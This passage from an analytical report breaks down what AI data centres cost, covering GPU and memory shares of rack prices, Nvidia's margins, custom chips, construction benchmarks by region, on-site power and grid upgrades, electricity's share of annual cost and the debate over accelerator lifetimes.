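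If the lower price still includes the modules at cost, the $1.1 million saving is Nvidia's markup. Nvidia would be charging about $1.6 million for modules that cost it less than $0.5 million. That cost would be about $9 per gigabyte, close to the $8 that SemiAnalysis estimated Nvidia was paying for this type of memory in early 2026.

Similar arrangements could spread to other parts. Wallstreetcn reported that more rack manufacturers are discussing consignment, in which the customer buys the main components and pays the manufacturer only to assemble them. Quanta expected some projects to switch in the second half of 2026. Consignment lowers the manufacturer's invoice, so estimates of hardware spending based on manufacturers' sales could miss the most expensive parts.

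### Where the stacked memory is counted

Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks of chips next to the processor, and a rack has 20.7 terabytes. Mujtaba and Boquillón say that Morgan Stanley counted HBM in its $2 million memory line, but Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, wrote that the line covers only memory outside the GPU.

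At Morgan Stanley's prices, the accelerators' share changes little whether or not the memory line includes HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory used in Rubin. Zafar reported that Bernstein could arrive at a similar rack price by assuming that HBM4 costs $16.60 per gigabyte, or $0.34 million per rack. If the memory line includes that amount, moving it to the GPU line would raise the accelerators' share from 51% to 55%.

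Whether HBM is counted as part of the accelerator matters more when HBM is expensive. Bernstein expected HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, slightly above the $48 it assumed before a later cut. At $53, the HBM in Bernstein's $9.1 million rack costs $1.1 million. GPUs then account for 44% of the rack's cost if HBM is counted separately and 56% if it is included with them. The higher figure is the better measure of accelerators' share because a GPU can't work without this memory and buyers get the two as one package.

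### What buyers have paid

Data Gravity, a newsletter on the website of the investment firm Wing, reviewed purchase orders for GB300 racks in August 2026. The buyer paid just under $5.0 million per rack, compared with Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $4 million and press reports of $6–6.5 million. The orders were small, and Data Gravity expected hyperscalers to get lower prices. It adjusted the figures slightly to keep the buyer anonymous.

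The GPUs cost about $3.4 million, or 68% of the price. Morgan Stanley's figure was 63%, so the two estimates differ less on the GPU share than on prices. Nvidia's products together, including CPUs, network cards and switches, made up more than 92% of the price. Power shelves, cooling, cabling, steel and assembly made up the rest. Treating Nvidia's whole share of a rack as GPU spending would therefore overstate GPU spending by about a third.

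Data Gravity estimates that a rack costs about $5.7 million once installed and connected, which lowers the GPUs' share to 60%. The estimate still excludes storage and the main switches that join racks into a cluster.

### What an accelerator costs to make

All these shares use Nvidia's selling prices, which are several times what its chips cost to produce. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* covers one of the main Blackwell GPUs, which sells for $30,000–40,000. That cost and price range imply a gross margin of about 80%.

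| Component of a B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Losses from failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Processor dies | $900 |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, are among the cheaper parts. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 for a silicon wafer and that about 60% of the large dies cut from it work. Packaging joins two dies and the memory into a single module. When packaging fails, the dies and memory are lost too, so Epoch AI added a cost for these losses. That cost could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700, because nobody outside the supply chain knows the failure rate.

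Manufacturers don't publish most of these costs, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and ran a simulation that drew values from all the ranges. Packaging was particularly hard to estimate. Epoch AI took TSMC's total packaging revenue, estimated how much came from Nvidia, and divided that amount by the number of Blackwell GPUs. The $6,400 is a reasonable estimate of manufacturing cost, but it leaves out research and software, which Nvidia has to pay for out of its margin.

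Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on a complete rack than on the chip alone. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs inside larger systems, whose other components likely have lower margins. Nvidia's overall gross margin was about 73% when Epoch AI published its estimate.

GPUs make up a much smaller share of a site's cost when valued at their production cost instead of their purchase price. In Bernstein's 2025 model of a GB200 site, each rack and its share of the facility cost $5.9 million. The rack's 72 GPUs accounted for $2.3 million of that, or 39%, at about $32,000 each. At a production cost of $6,400 each, they would come to $0.46 million, or 11% of the reduced total, with everything else still at its purchase price.

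A buyer planning a budget needs the 39% figure, while the 11% is closer to the share of the site's cost that goes into manufacturing the accelerators. By the same arithmetic, the HBM costs about $209,000 per rack, or 3.5% of the $5.9 million, which fits Bernstein's estimate that memory makers receive 3 to 4 cents of each dollar spent on a site.

### How custom chips change the share

A hyperscaler that designs its own accelerator avoids Nvidia's margin, but it usually pays a smaller one to a partner such as Broadcom. If a custom chip performed as well as a B200 and cost the same $6,400 to make, the hyperscaler would pay $14,200 for it at the 55% gross margin that Bernstein assumed for Broadcom. The table applies this price to Bernstein's GB200 site, with all other costs unchanged.

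| Value of each accelerator | 72 accelerators | Share of IT equipment | Share of whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 (80% margin) | $2.30m | 68% | 39% |
| $14,200 (55% margin) | $1.02m | 48% | 22% |
| $6,400 (cost to make) | $0.46m | 30% | 11% |

In this example, the company gets the same computing capacity for 22% less, and the accelerators' share of the site drops from 39% to 22%. Bernstein's own estimate of the saving in 2025 was similar, at 19%. The facility's share rises from 42% to 54% because the same building is now part of a smaller total.

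Real custom chips don't match Nvidia's exactly. If one does less work than a B200, the company needs more of them, along with more boards, network connections and floor space, and loses some of the saving. Designing a chip also costs money, but engineers' salaries normally count as research expenses, not capex. Some of what the company used to pay Nvidia in the chip price therefore moves out of its capital spending.

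Bernstein estimated in October 2026 that systems with Google's TPUs account for 67% of the cost of a site, compared with 68% for Vera Rubin racks, which suggests that a lower margin needn't reduce the hardware share much. But Bernstein compared sites with equal power, and comparing sites with equal computing capacity could give a different result. The estimates also don't give separate figures for the chips inside those systems, so they don't show how much of the 67% pays for accelerators.

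Custom chips probably lower the accelerators' share of the hardware bill for a given amount of computing, but the size of the reduction is much less certain, and rental prices don't settle it either. The technology site Wccftech, reporting on research by Morgan Stanley, put the rent for a pod of Google's v6e TPUs at 40–50% below that of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and noted that Google does not publish the pods' purchase price. The lower rent could reflect cheaper chips, less computing power or a decision by Google to undercut Nvidia.

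### Component prices in 2026

HBM's share of the cost of AI chips was rising well before 2026. Epoch AI estimated that it grew from 52% of component spending on chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If all the component costs are off in the least favourable directions, the first figure could be anywhere from 42% to 62% and the second from 54% to 73%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Higher prices explain only part of the rise in HBM spending, because chips also gained more memory.

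The price of ordinary memory also became a problem in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in May that buyers with supply contracts were paying $12–16 per gigabyte for DDR5, the standard type in servers and PCs, while the price for immediate delivery averaged about $20. Bernstein expected Nvidia to pass higher memory costs on to its customers.

Microsoft has given the clearest figure for what higher component prices cost a buyer. On its April 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood forecast capex of roughly $190 billion for the calendar year, including about $25 billion from those higher prices. She did not say which components were responsible, and the $25 billion presumably covers ordinary servers as well as AI hardware. Meta also raised its 2026 capex forecast by $10 billion and cited component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

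Microsoft's capex rose from $31.9 billion in the March quarter to $41 billion in the June quarter. Hood had forecast that about $5 billion of the increase would come from higher component prices. If she was right, more than half of the $9.1 billion increase went to higher prices rather than additional equipment.

Higher memory prices raise the hardware share of a project even if the company buys no extra machines. Suppose that a company plans to buy 100 racks at $6 million each and put them in a $300 million facility. Each rack contains $3.6 million of GPUs, $1 million of memory and $1.4 million of other parts. If the price of memory doubles before the company places its order, the budget changes like this:

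| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100 racks | $600m | $700m |
| Facility | $300m | $300m |
| Total | $900m | $1,000m |
| Hardware share | 67% | 70% |
| GPU share | 40% | 36% |

The company buys the same 7,200 GPUs at the same price, but the hardware share rises by three percentage points while the GPU share falls by four. Treating all the hardware as GPUs would therefore wrongly suggest that the company was putting more of its money into accelerators.

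Microsoft's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for a whole company. About two thirds of its capex in the March and June quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. At that rate, its $190 billion forecast included about $127 billion for these assets. If the whole $25 billion price increase fell on them, they would have cost $102 billion at the old prices, or 62% of a $165 billion budget. Higher prices would then have raised their share of capex by five percentage points, and using the old prices to estimate how much hardware the $127 billion buys would give a figure about 25% too high.

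In July Hood said the forecast had been cut to $175 billion entirely because of the change in lease accounting, so the estimated cost of higher component prices had not changed. By October the forecast was about $170 billion. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that delays in capacity from outside suppliers had also held down capex in the September quarter.

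Short-lived assets made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex that quarter, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* lists higher memory and storage costs as part of that spending. *微软，业绩全面超预期*, from the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), puts the share a year earlier at half. Memory prices can't explain the whole increase, because spending on long-lived assets such as buildings also fell, from about $17 billion to $11 billion. If it had stayed at $17 billion, the short-lived share would have been about 66%.

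## What data-centre construction costs include

Construction makes up about a third of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of that third also goes to equipment. Electrical and cooling systems account for about four fifths of construction costs, and walls, floors and roofs for roughly a tenth.

### Inside the construction bill

The consultancy Turner & Townsend manages building projects and collects data on their costs. Its 2025 edition of *Data centre construction cost trends* gives each component's share of the average US construction cost, both for conventional air-cooled data centres and for the liquid-cooled type that AI servers need. It estimates that the liquid-cooled type costs 7–10% more for similar computing capacity. The dollar columns below apply those shares to an air-cooled facility costing $10 million per megawatt and a liquid-cooled one costing 8.5% more.

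| Category | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Air-cooled, per MW | Liquid-cooled, per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems | 54% | 48% | $5.4m | $5.2m |
| Mechanical systems, mainly cooling | 22% | 33% | $2.2m | $3.6m |
| Shell and architecture | 14% | 9% | $1.4m | $1.0m |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Total | 100% | 100% | $10.0m | $10.9m |

Cooling costs rise by more than 60%, but the total rises much less because the building shrinks and the electrical systems get slightly cheaper.

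In Epoch AI's model of a typical site, construction accounts for $12 million of the $38 million spent per megawatt of IT power. If 9% of that $12 million pays for the building's shell (its walls and roof), the shell takes about 3 cents of each dollar spent on the whole site. In Bernstein's October model, "land and buildings", a broader category, takes 11 cents.

Labour is not a separate category, since an electrician's wages count as electrical costs and a bricklayer's as part of the shell. Contractors also add a contingency, an allowance for things that go wrong, and Turner & Townsend's methodology includes both this and the contractors' profit margin. The allowance seems to be growing. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports a Turner & Townsend executive as saying that contractors were building extra financial protection into their prices.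 US costs rose 13% in 2026, about three times the average annual rate of the past decade, and part of that increase may come from this protection rather than from higher labour or material costs.

The index leaves out architects' and engineers' fees, as well as land. Land is usually a small part of a large site's cost. For a hypothetical one-gigawatt campus, 1,000 acres at $200,000 an acre would cost $200 million, less than 1% of the campus's total cost. But at ten times that price, which is conceivable near a major city, the land would cost $2 billion, more than the shell.

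### The main benchmarks

Consultancies quote construction costs per watt or per megawatt of IT capacity, and $12 per watt equals $12 million per megawatt. The benchmarks below come from Turner & Townsend, the property firm JLL and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The exclusions given for Turner & Townsend come from its 2025 edition.

| | Turner & Townsend 2026 | JLL 2026 | KPMG 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
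| Cost per MW | $12.1m (North American average) | $11.3m (global average, forecast) | $6.7–8.5m, plus $3.5–3.8m for owner-supplied equipment (European markets) |
| Evidence | Over 500 live or recent projects | JLL's own research | Interviews with experts |
| Standard design | 60 MW | 50 MW, one tenant, air-cooled | New cloud data centre at 2025 prices |
| Leaves out | Land, utility works, site works, professional fees, IT equipment | Land, IT equipment | Substations, fibre connections, tenant's fit-out, major grid reinforcement |

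KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts construction in Spain at $6.7 million per megawatt, but that figure covers only what the main contractor supplies. Owners often buy the large electrical and cooling units themselves and have the contractor install them, which adds $3.5 million per megawatt in Spain. The total of $10.2 million is close to the $10.0 million that Turner & Townsend reported for Madrid in 2025. Comparing the $6.7 million with another firm's total would make construction look much cheaper in KPMG's data than it is.

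JLL's label can mislead in a similar way. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* describes its $11.3 million per megawatt as the cost of "shell and core". Turner & Townsend uses almost the same label for a category worth only $1.0–1.4 million in the table above, so JLL's figure must include most of the electrical and cooling systems. JLL puts the tenant's "tech fit-out" for AI, mainly computers and networks, at up to $25 million per megawatt. At $25 million, the facility accounts for 31% of the site's cost, or 33% with the 10% that JLL adds for liquid cooling in *Construction costs are relatively uniform across AMER and EMEA*.

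This agrees well with the two-thirds share for IT equipment in the engineering models, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI took its building costs from Turner & Townsend, so their figures aren't independent, and $25 million is the top of JLL's range. For all data centres built from 2026 to 2030, including those for ordinary computing, JLL forecasts $1.2 trillion of property value and $1–2 trillion of tenants' equipment, which would put the facility at 38–55% of the total.

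None of the benchmarks covers everything a developer pays for. If design fees, land, site works and a substation add 15% to a benchmark of $12 million per megawatt, the facility costs $13.8 million per megawatt. More inclusive models give similar figures. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $13.2 million per megawatt of IT power, excluding its separate power infrastructure, and Bernstein's October estimate is $14.6 million.

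### How costs vary by place

CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) lists prices from Turner & Townsend's latest index:

| Market | Cost per watt |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | $18.28 |
| Zurich | $15.93 |
| Singapore | $15.39 |
| Silicon Valley | $15.01 |
| European average | $12.76 |
| North American average | $12.06 |
| Middle Eastern average | $9.93 |
| Mumbai | $6.83 |
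| Shanghai | $5.79 |

The same standard building costs more than three times as much in Tokyo as in Shanghai. Costs also vary within countries. In the 2025 index, building in Silicon Valley cost $13.30 per watt, 40% more than the $9.50 in Charlotte, North Carolina.

KPMG's figures suggest that construction costs vary by location mainly because contractors' prices do. Contractors charge 26% more in the UK than in Spain, while the cost of owner-supplied equipment varies by only 8% across Europe, because a few manufacturers sell the same generators and chillers everywhere. The differences in contractors' prices come mostly from wages, planning rules and how many contractors compete for the work. New markets can also be expensive at first. Lagos entered Turner & Townsend's index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market in the world, and fell to 27th a year later as local suppliers gained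 experience.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* put construction costs at $5.5–6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8–12 million in the US. ChinaTalk used the midpoints to calculate that a 400-megawatt data centre would cost $1.6 billion less to build in China. The Shanghai price in Turner & Townsend's index falls within ChinaTalk's range for China.

Prices from different years are harder to compare. Tokyo's price rose 20% from the 2025 index to the 2026 index, but Turner & Townsend also changed its standard design from 30–50 megawatts to the 60 megawatts reported in Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*. Exchange rates also affect the dollar figures.

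### What AI changes in the building

Each AI rack draws more power than a conventional one, so a data centre of a given power capacity needs far fewer racks. Loizeau (2026), of the consultancy Analysys Mason, pointed out in *Building AI data centres at half the cost* that 100 megawatts of computing takes roughly 10,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only about 1,000 at 100 kilowatts. Fewer racks need less floor space, so the building shell makes up a smaller share of construction costs.

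Turner & Townsend's premium of 7–10% for liquid cooling is probably the best available estimate for a US site. VnExpress' *Singapore ranked world’s 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* also cited the firm as saying that capital spending was rising by 20–40%, largely because of advanced cooling and electrical upgrades, as racks went from about 3 kilowatts to more than 100. The lower figure compares two kinds of data centre with similar IT capacity, while the higher one seems to describe a change in the industry over a longer period and may cover more than construction.

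Liquid cooling can also save money. Loizeau says liquid-cooled servers can accept coolant at 30–45°C, while air-cooled halls generally need chilled water at about 20°C. When the coolant can be around 40°C, fans and radiators outside the building can often cool it all year, depending on the climate, so the operator can leave out most of the chillers. Cooling costs rise in Turner & Townsend's averages, so presumably many of the sites in its data still have chillers.

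Warmer coolant also cuts the power used for cooling. Loizeau gives a PUE of 1.1–1.2 for these designs and 1.3–1.5 for efficient air-cooled ones. With a 100-megawatt grid connection, a site with a PUE of 1.4 can run 71 megawatts of computers, and one with a PUE of 1.15 can run 87. At Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt, the second site can run about $400 million more IT equipment. Where grid power is scarce, that extra capacity may matter more to the owner than the price of the chillers.

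The largest potential saving comes from reducing redundancy, the spare equipment that keeps a data centre running when something fails. Conventional cloud sites often use a "2N" design, in which two complete chains of electrical equipment can each carry the full load, so a 100-megawatt hall needs 200 megawatts of equipment. In the "4N/3" design that Loizeau describes at some neoclouds, four chains share a load that any three could carry, which takes 133 megawatts, a third less. Some operators go further and keep batteries and diesel generators only for storage, networking and control systems, so the GPUs stop if the power fails.

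This can be a sensible trade for training, because developers regularly save a model's progress and can restart from the last saved copy after a failure. If full backup costs $2 million per megawatt, backing up 100 megawatts costs $200 million, or $26 million a year at Epoch AI's annualised factor for facilities. The IT equipment it protects costs $2.6 billion, or about $71,000 per hour of ownership. Counting only the cost of idle equipment, the backup would have to prevent about 365 hours of downtime a year to pay for itself, far more than sites on a reliable grid lose. The calculation leaves out slow restarts, damaged equipment and customers who pay for guaranteed service. Loizeau expects that some of these sites will need retrofitting if they later serve users who can't tolerate interruptions.

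Loizeau estimates that neoclouds build for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud facilities, with savings from smaller buildings, simpler cooling, less backup and factory-made modules that can shorten construction from 24 months to 12. The article gives no breakdown of these savings, and half looks like the best case. In Bernstein's 2025 model, batteries, generators, turbines and cooling make up only a third of a facility's cost, so even a site with none of them would need other large savings to reach half. Turner & Townsend, using data from actual projects, found that liquid-cooled sites cost more than conventional ones on average, perhaps because most owners still pay for plenty of redundancy.

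The next table shows how much these choices matter for a whole site, with IT equipment fixed at $26 million per megawatt:

| Facility | Facility cost per MW | Whole site per MW | Facility share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the typical cost | $6.0m | $32.0m | 19% |
| Mumbai price | $6.8m | $32.8m | 21% |
| Typical (Epoch AI) | $12.0m | $38.0m | 32% |
| Typical plus 10% for liquid cooling | $13.2m | $39.2m | 34% |
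| Tokyo price | $18.3m | $44.3m | 41% |

Halving the cost of the facility makes the whole site 16% cheaper and raises IT's share of the cost from 68% to 81%. The liquid-cooling premium hardly changes that share. A single typical figure is therefore reasonable for large US sites built to similar standards, but not for a neocloud site with little redundancy or a data centre in Tokyo.

### Power equipment and on-site generation

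Grid electricity arrives at high voltage. In a substation, usually at the edge of the site, large transformers lower the voltage and switchgear can cut off a faulty circuit. Smaller transformers near the halls lower it again. The current then passes through the uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries last for a few minutes.

Construction benchmarks generally count the equipment inside the building but leave out the connection to the grid. KPMG excludes substations, and Turner & Townsend excludes utility works. Yet KPMG reports that connection works and outside electrical infrastructure are becoming a larger part of project capital in several leading markets. As an indication of their size, Van Nieuwerburgh puts power infrastructure for a 200-megawatt campus at $0.4 billion, which adds 18% to the $2.2 billion cost of the facility.

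Developers increasingly build power generation as well, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. JLL puts the average wait in the main data-centre markets at more than four years. In Turner & Townsend's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said connections typically take one to two years and 32% reported longer waits. The survey covers many smaller markets, which may explain the shorter times. Some places, including Ireland and Texas, now require certain data centres to provide their own power, according to JLL.

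Gas turbines burn gas to spin a generator. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and come in modules that can be added in stages. Both need spare units if the site has no grid connection. Large batteries can cover short peaks in demand, but they need another power source to charge them.

A data-centre owner that buys turbines for a gas plant like the one at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene pays in advance for part of the electricity it would otherwise have bought over many years. A hypothetical one-gigawatt site draws 800 megawatts on average, or 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its gas plant costs $2.5 billion, within the range McKinsey assumed for generation and transmission, and lasts 20 years. The example assumes a 10% cost of capital and 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas and upkeep, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 9 cents for US grid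 power.

| | Grid power | Own gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capex at the start | none | $2.5bn |
| Operating cost per year | $630m | $280m |
| Annualised cost of the plant | none | $290m |
| Total cost per year | $630m | $570m |

The yearly power bill falls by more than half, but the full cost of power falls by only about 10% because higher capital spending offsets most of the saving. Even that 10% would disappear if gas and upkeep cost 5 cents. The data centre would therefore look more expensive to an analyst who counted only capital spending and much cheaper to one who counted only the electricity bill.

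An on-site power plant can be worth building even if its electricity costs more than the grid's. A gigawatt site holds about $20 billion of IT equipment, which costs nearly $5 billion a year to own whether or not it has electricity. If the plant lets the site start running a year earlier, that can justify a lot of expensive generation.

If another company owns the turbines or fuel cells and sells their output to the site, none of the $2.5 billion counts as the data-centre owner's capital spending. The owner instead pays for the plant gradually through the price of electricity. The owners of two identical sites can therefore report different capital costs if only one of them owns its power plant.

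### Who pays for grid upgrades

A large data centre may also need new transmission lines, or bigger substations far from the site. The utility normally owns these, but several parties can pay for them. If a site requires $100 million of upgrades and the utility recovers the money over 20 years at 8%, it would collect $10.2 million a year.

- If the data centre's owner pays the utility upfront, the $100 million will usually count as part of the cost of developing the site and appear in capex.
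- If the utility builds the upgrades and charges the data centre through a special tariff, the owner reports $10.2 million a year of operating cost and no capex.
- If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers and the data centre uses 5% of the power, the owner pays about $0.5 million a year. Households and other businesses pay the remaining $9.7 million.

In the last case, almost none of the cost appears in the owner's accounts, although the data centre caused it. Technology companies' total capital spending therefore understates what the economy spends on supplying them with power.

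The US Congress is trying to shift more of this cost to data centres. In September 2026, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). In November, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a broader energy bill that would direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, said data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

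That averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of the capex that the four largest hyperscalers forecast for 2026. It would affect other electricity customers much more than it would affect the split between chips and buildings. How much of it would count as capex depends on whether regulators make data centres pay upfront or through monthly bills.

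## Electricity's share of annual cost

Electricity makes up about 7% of the annual cost of owning and running a large AI data centre in the US. If power is expensive and the machines run at full load all year, the share can reach 15–20%. The share is lower when a company replaces its accelerators more often, because it spends more on chips each year while its power bill stays the same.

### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

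Owners pay for electricity every year but buy equipment once and use it for several years, so electricity as a percentage of the purchase price depends on how many years of bills the analyst includes. For a site that costs $38 billion to build and $0.6 billion a year to power, one year of electricity is 1.6% of the purchase price and ten years is 16%. The ten-year comparison isn't fair either, because the owner will probably have replaced the computers at least once by then.

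The solution is to convert the price into an annualised cost:

annualised cost = price × r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, n is the equipment's lifetime in years, and the fraction is the capital recovery factor.

If a rack costs $5 million and lasts five years, and the cost of capital is 8%, the capital recovery factor is 0.08 × 1.469 / 0.469, or about 0.25, and the rack costs $1.25 million a year. This annual charge works like equal repayments on a loan. In the first year, $400,000 is a return on the $5 million and about $850,000 repays part of the purchase price. By the fifth year, the return is only about $93,000. Depreciation alone would be $1 million a year, so using it would omit a fifth of the rack's annual capital cost.

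If this rack draws 142 kilowatts at full load, like the GB300 racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, its electricity costs about $84,000 a year at the prices and running hours in Epoch AI's model. That is 6% of the combined annual cost of the rack and its power, excluding the building.

### Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI modelled a site with one gigawatt of IT power that a US hyperscaler owns and runs on grid electricity. The power bill takes four steps:

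1. The IT equipment uses 71% of its one gigawatt on average, or 710 megawatts. This is the mean of four estimates collected by the energy researcher Tyler Norris.
2. Cooling and losses raise that to 809 megawatts, at the average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities.
3. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours.
4. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $591 million.

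The electricity price is an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, weighted by the number of data-centre projects there. Electricity makes up 7% of the site's total annual cost of about $8.5 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the total annual cost, and all operating costs come to $0.9 billion a year. The remaining shares can be estimated from the capital costs. Multiplying the cost of IT equipment, about $26 billion, by Epoch AI's annual cost factor of 0.24 gives $6.2 billion a year. Subtracting $5.1 billion for servers leaves $1.1 billion for networking. The other $12 billion of capital cost, at a factor of 0.13, adds $1.6 billion a year.

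| Item | Cost per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1bn | 60% |
| Networking | about $1.1bn | about 13% |
| Facility, including substations and outside cabling | about $1.6bn | about 18% |
| Electricity | $0.59bn | 7% |
| Maintenance, labour, land, taxes and water | about $0.3bn | about 4% |

The items add up to slightly more than $8.5 billion because the two factors are rounded. The facility accounts for about a third of the purchase price but less than a fifth of the yearly cost, because it outlasts the IT equipment. At an 8% cost of capital, Epoch AI's factors correspond to lifetimes of about five years for IT equipment and 12 for the facility.

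The model updates an earlier one for a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's older H100 servers. Those servers cost $10.8 million per megawatt each year, compared with $8.5 million in the current model. If the older site had paid as much per megawatt for electricity as the new one, electricity's share would have been 5.5%. The share can therefore change over time because server costs change, even if electricity costs don't.

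*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) gives an older and lower estimate, with energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. That cost includes research staff pay, one of the largest items, which is part of an AI developer's budget but not a data centre's.

### Why some power bills are twice as high

Bernstein's estimate for a one-gigawatt site, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, is $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, $1.3 billion buys almost exactly what one gigawatt uses if it never drops below full load:

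1 GW × 8,760 hours × 15 cents = $1.31 billion

Bernstein's gigawatt covers the whole facility's power, so it already includes cooling. Mujtaba reported that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, gave the same $1.3 billion figure, and Liu's other figures also match Bernstein's.

The electricity price accounts for most of the gap with Epoch AI. Fifteen cents per kilowatt-hour is 80% more than 8.34 cents, while running at full load uses only 24% more energy than Epoch AI's site. The difference between the two estimates is larger than it looks, because a hyperscaler site with one gigawatt of facility power has about 0.83 gigawatts of IT power, and its bill would be $0.49 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions.

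The next table changes the electricity assumptions in Epoch AI's model and keeps every other cost the same.

| Assumptions | Electricity per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's | $0.59bn | 7% |
| PUE of 1.4 | $0.73bn | 8% |
| Full load all year | $0.83bn | 10% |
| 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1.06bn | 12% |
| 15 cents and full load | $1.50bn | 16% |
| 15 cents, full load and PUE of 1.4 | $1.84bn | 19% |

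The 1.4 is Epoch AI's peak PUE, so the rows that use it overstate a year's electricity.

Fifteen cents per kilowatt-hour is probably too high for a typical US site. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that the average US price has ranged between about 15 and 20 cents since 2000, after inflation, but industrial customers generally pay much less than households. The price could still be realistic in a country with expensive power. Full load all year is less realistic anywhere, because owners keep some capacity spare and servers draw less power while waiting for work. The $1.3 billion is therefore best read as an upper estimate for a US site.

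Electricity's share changes with the price of the hardware, even if the power bill stays the same. Applying Epoch AI's two factors to Bernstein's capital costs gives a share of 16% for the GB200 site of 2025, 12% for the Vera Rubin site of June 2026 and 14% after Bernstein cut its rack price estimate in October. These calculations exclude staff and maintenance, which Bernstein considers small.

Some sources compare electricity with depreciation instead of total cost. Liu said that hardware depreciation was six times the power bill, or about $7.8 billion a year. That roughly matches spreading either the $32.4 billion rack bill over four years or the whole $47 billion over six. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that depreciation of IT equipment is about seven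 times the cost of electricity. These ratios imply that electricity is 13–14% of the two costs combined. Its share of the full annual cost would be lower, because the comparison leaves out the return on capital and the cost of the building.

Assuming a price of 7.5 cents, Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found that electricity costs less than 5% of the revenue of a US data centre full of Blackwell GPUs. Electricity's share of revenue is smaller than its share of cost whenever the data centre makes a profit, so this figure doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's 7% of cost.

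### How equipment life changes the share

Epoch AI also calculated that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

| Life of IT equipment | Total per year | Electricity's share | Share at 15 cents and full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13bn | 5% | 11% |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5bn | 7% | 16% |
| 7 years | $7bn | 8% | 19% |

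The cost of capital has less effect on electricity's share. If IT equipment lasts five years and the facility lasts 12, raising the cost of capital from 6% to 12% increases the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site from $8.5 billion to about $10 billion and lowers electricity's share from 7% to 6%. Electricity is therefore a somewhat smaller share of annual cost for a neocloud that borrows at high interest rates than for a hyperscaler with the same equipment and power bill.

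Epoch AI based its estimates of server lifetimes partly on hyperscalers' depreciation policies. If those policies assume servers last longer than they do, the model's annual chip cost is too low and its electricity share is too high.

### The dispute over how long accelerators last

The investor Michael Burry argues that the assumed lives of AI chips are far too generous. In *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Duprey (2026) reports that Burry called stretching these lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimated that it would lead the industry to understate depreciation, and so overstate its pre-tax profits, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft and Alphabet have changed the assumed lives of some classes of server to four to six years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks each release shortens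 the economic life of those already installed.

#### Wear and failure

The evidence that GPUs physically wear out in three years is weak. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) traced the claim that GPUs last one to three years under heavy use to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilised.

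People also cite a GPU failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions to the training run, or about nine per hundred GPUs a year. Meta was counting interruptions rather than dead GPUs, and most memory errors go away after the system stops using the faulty part of the memory and restarts.

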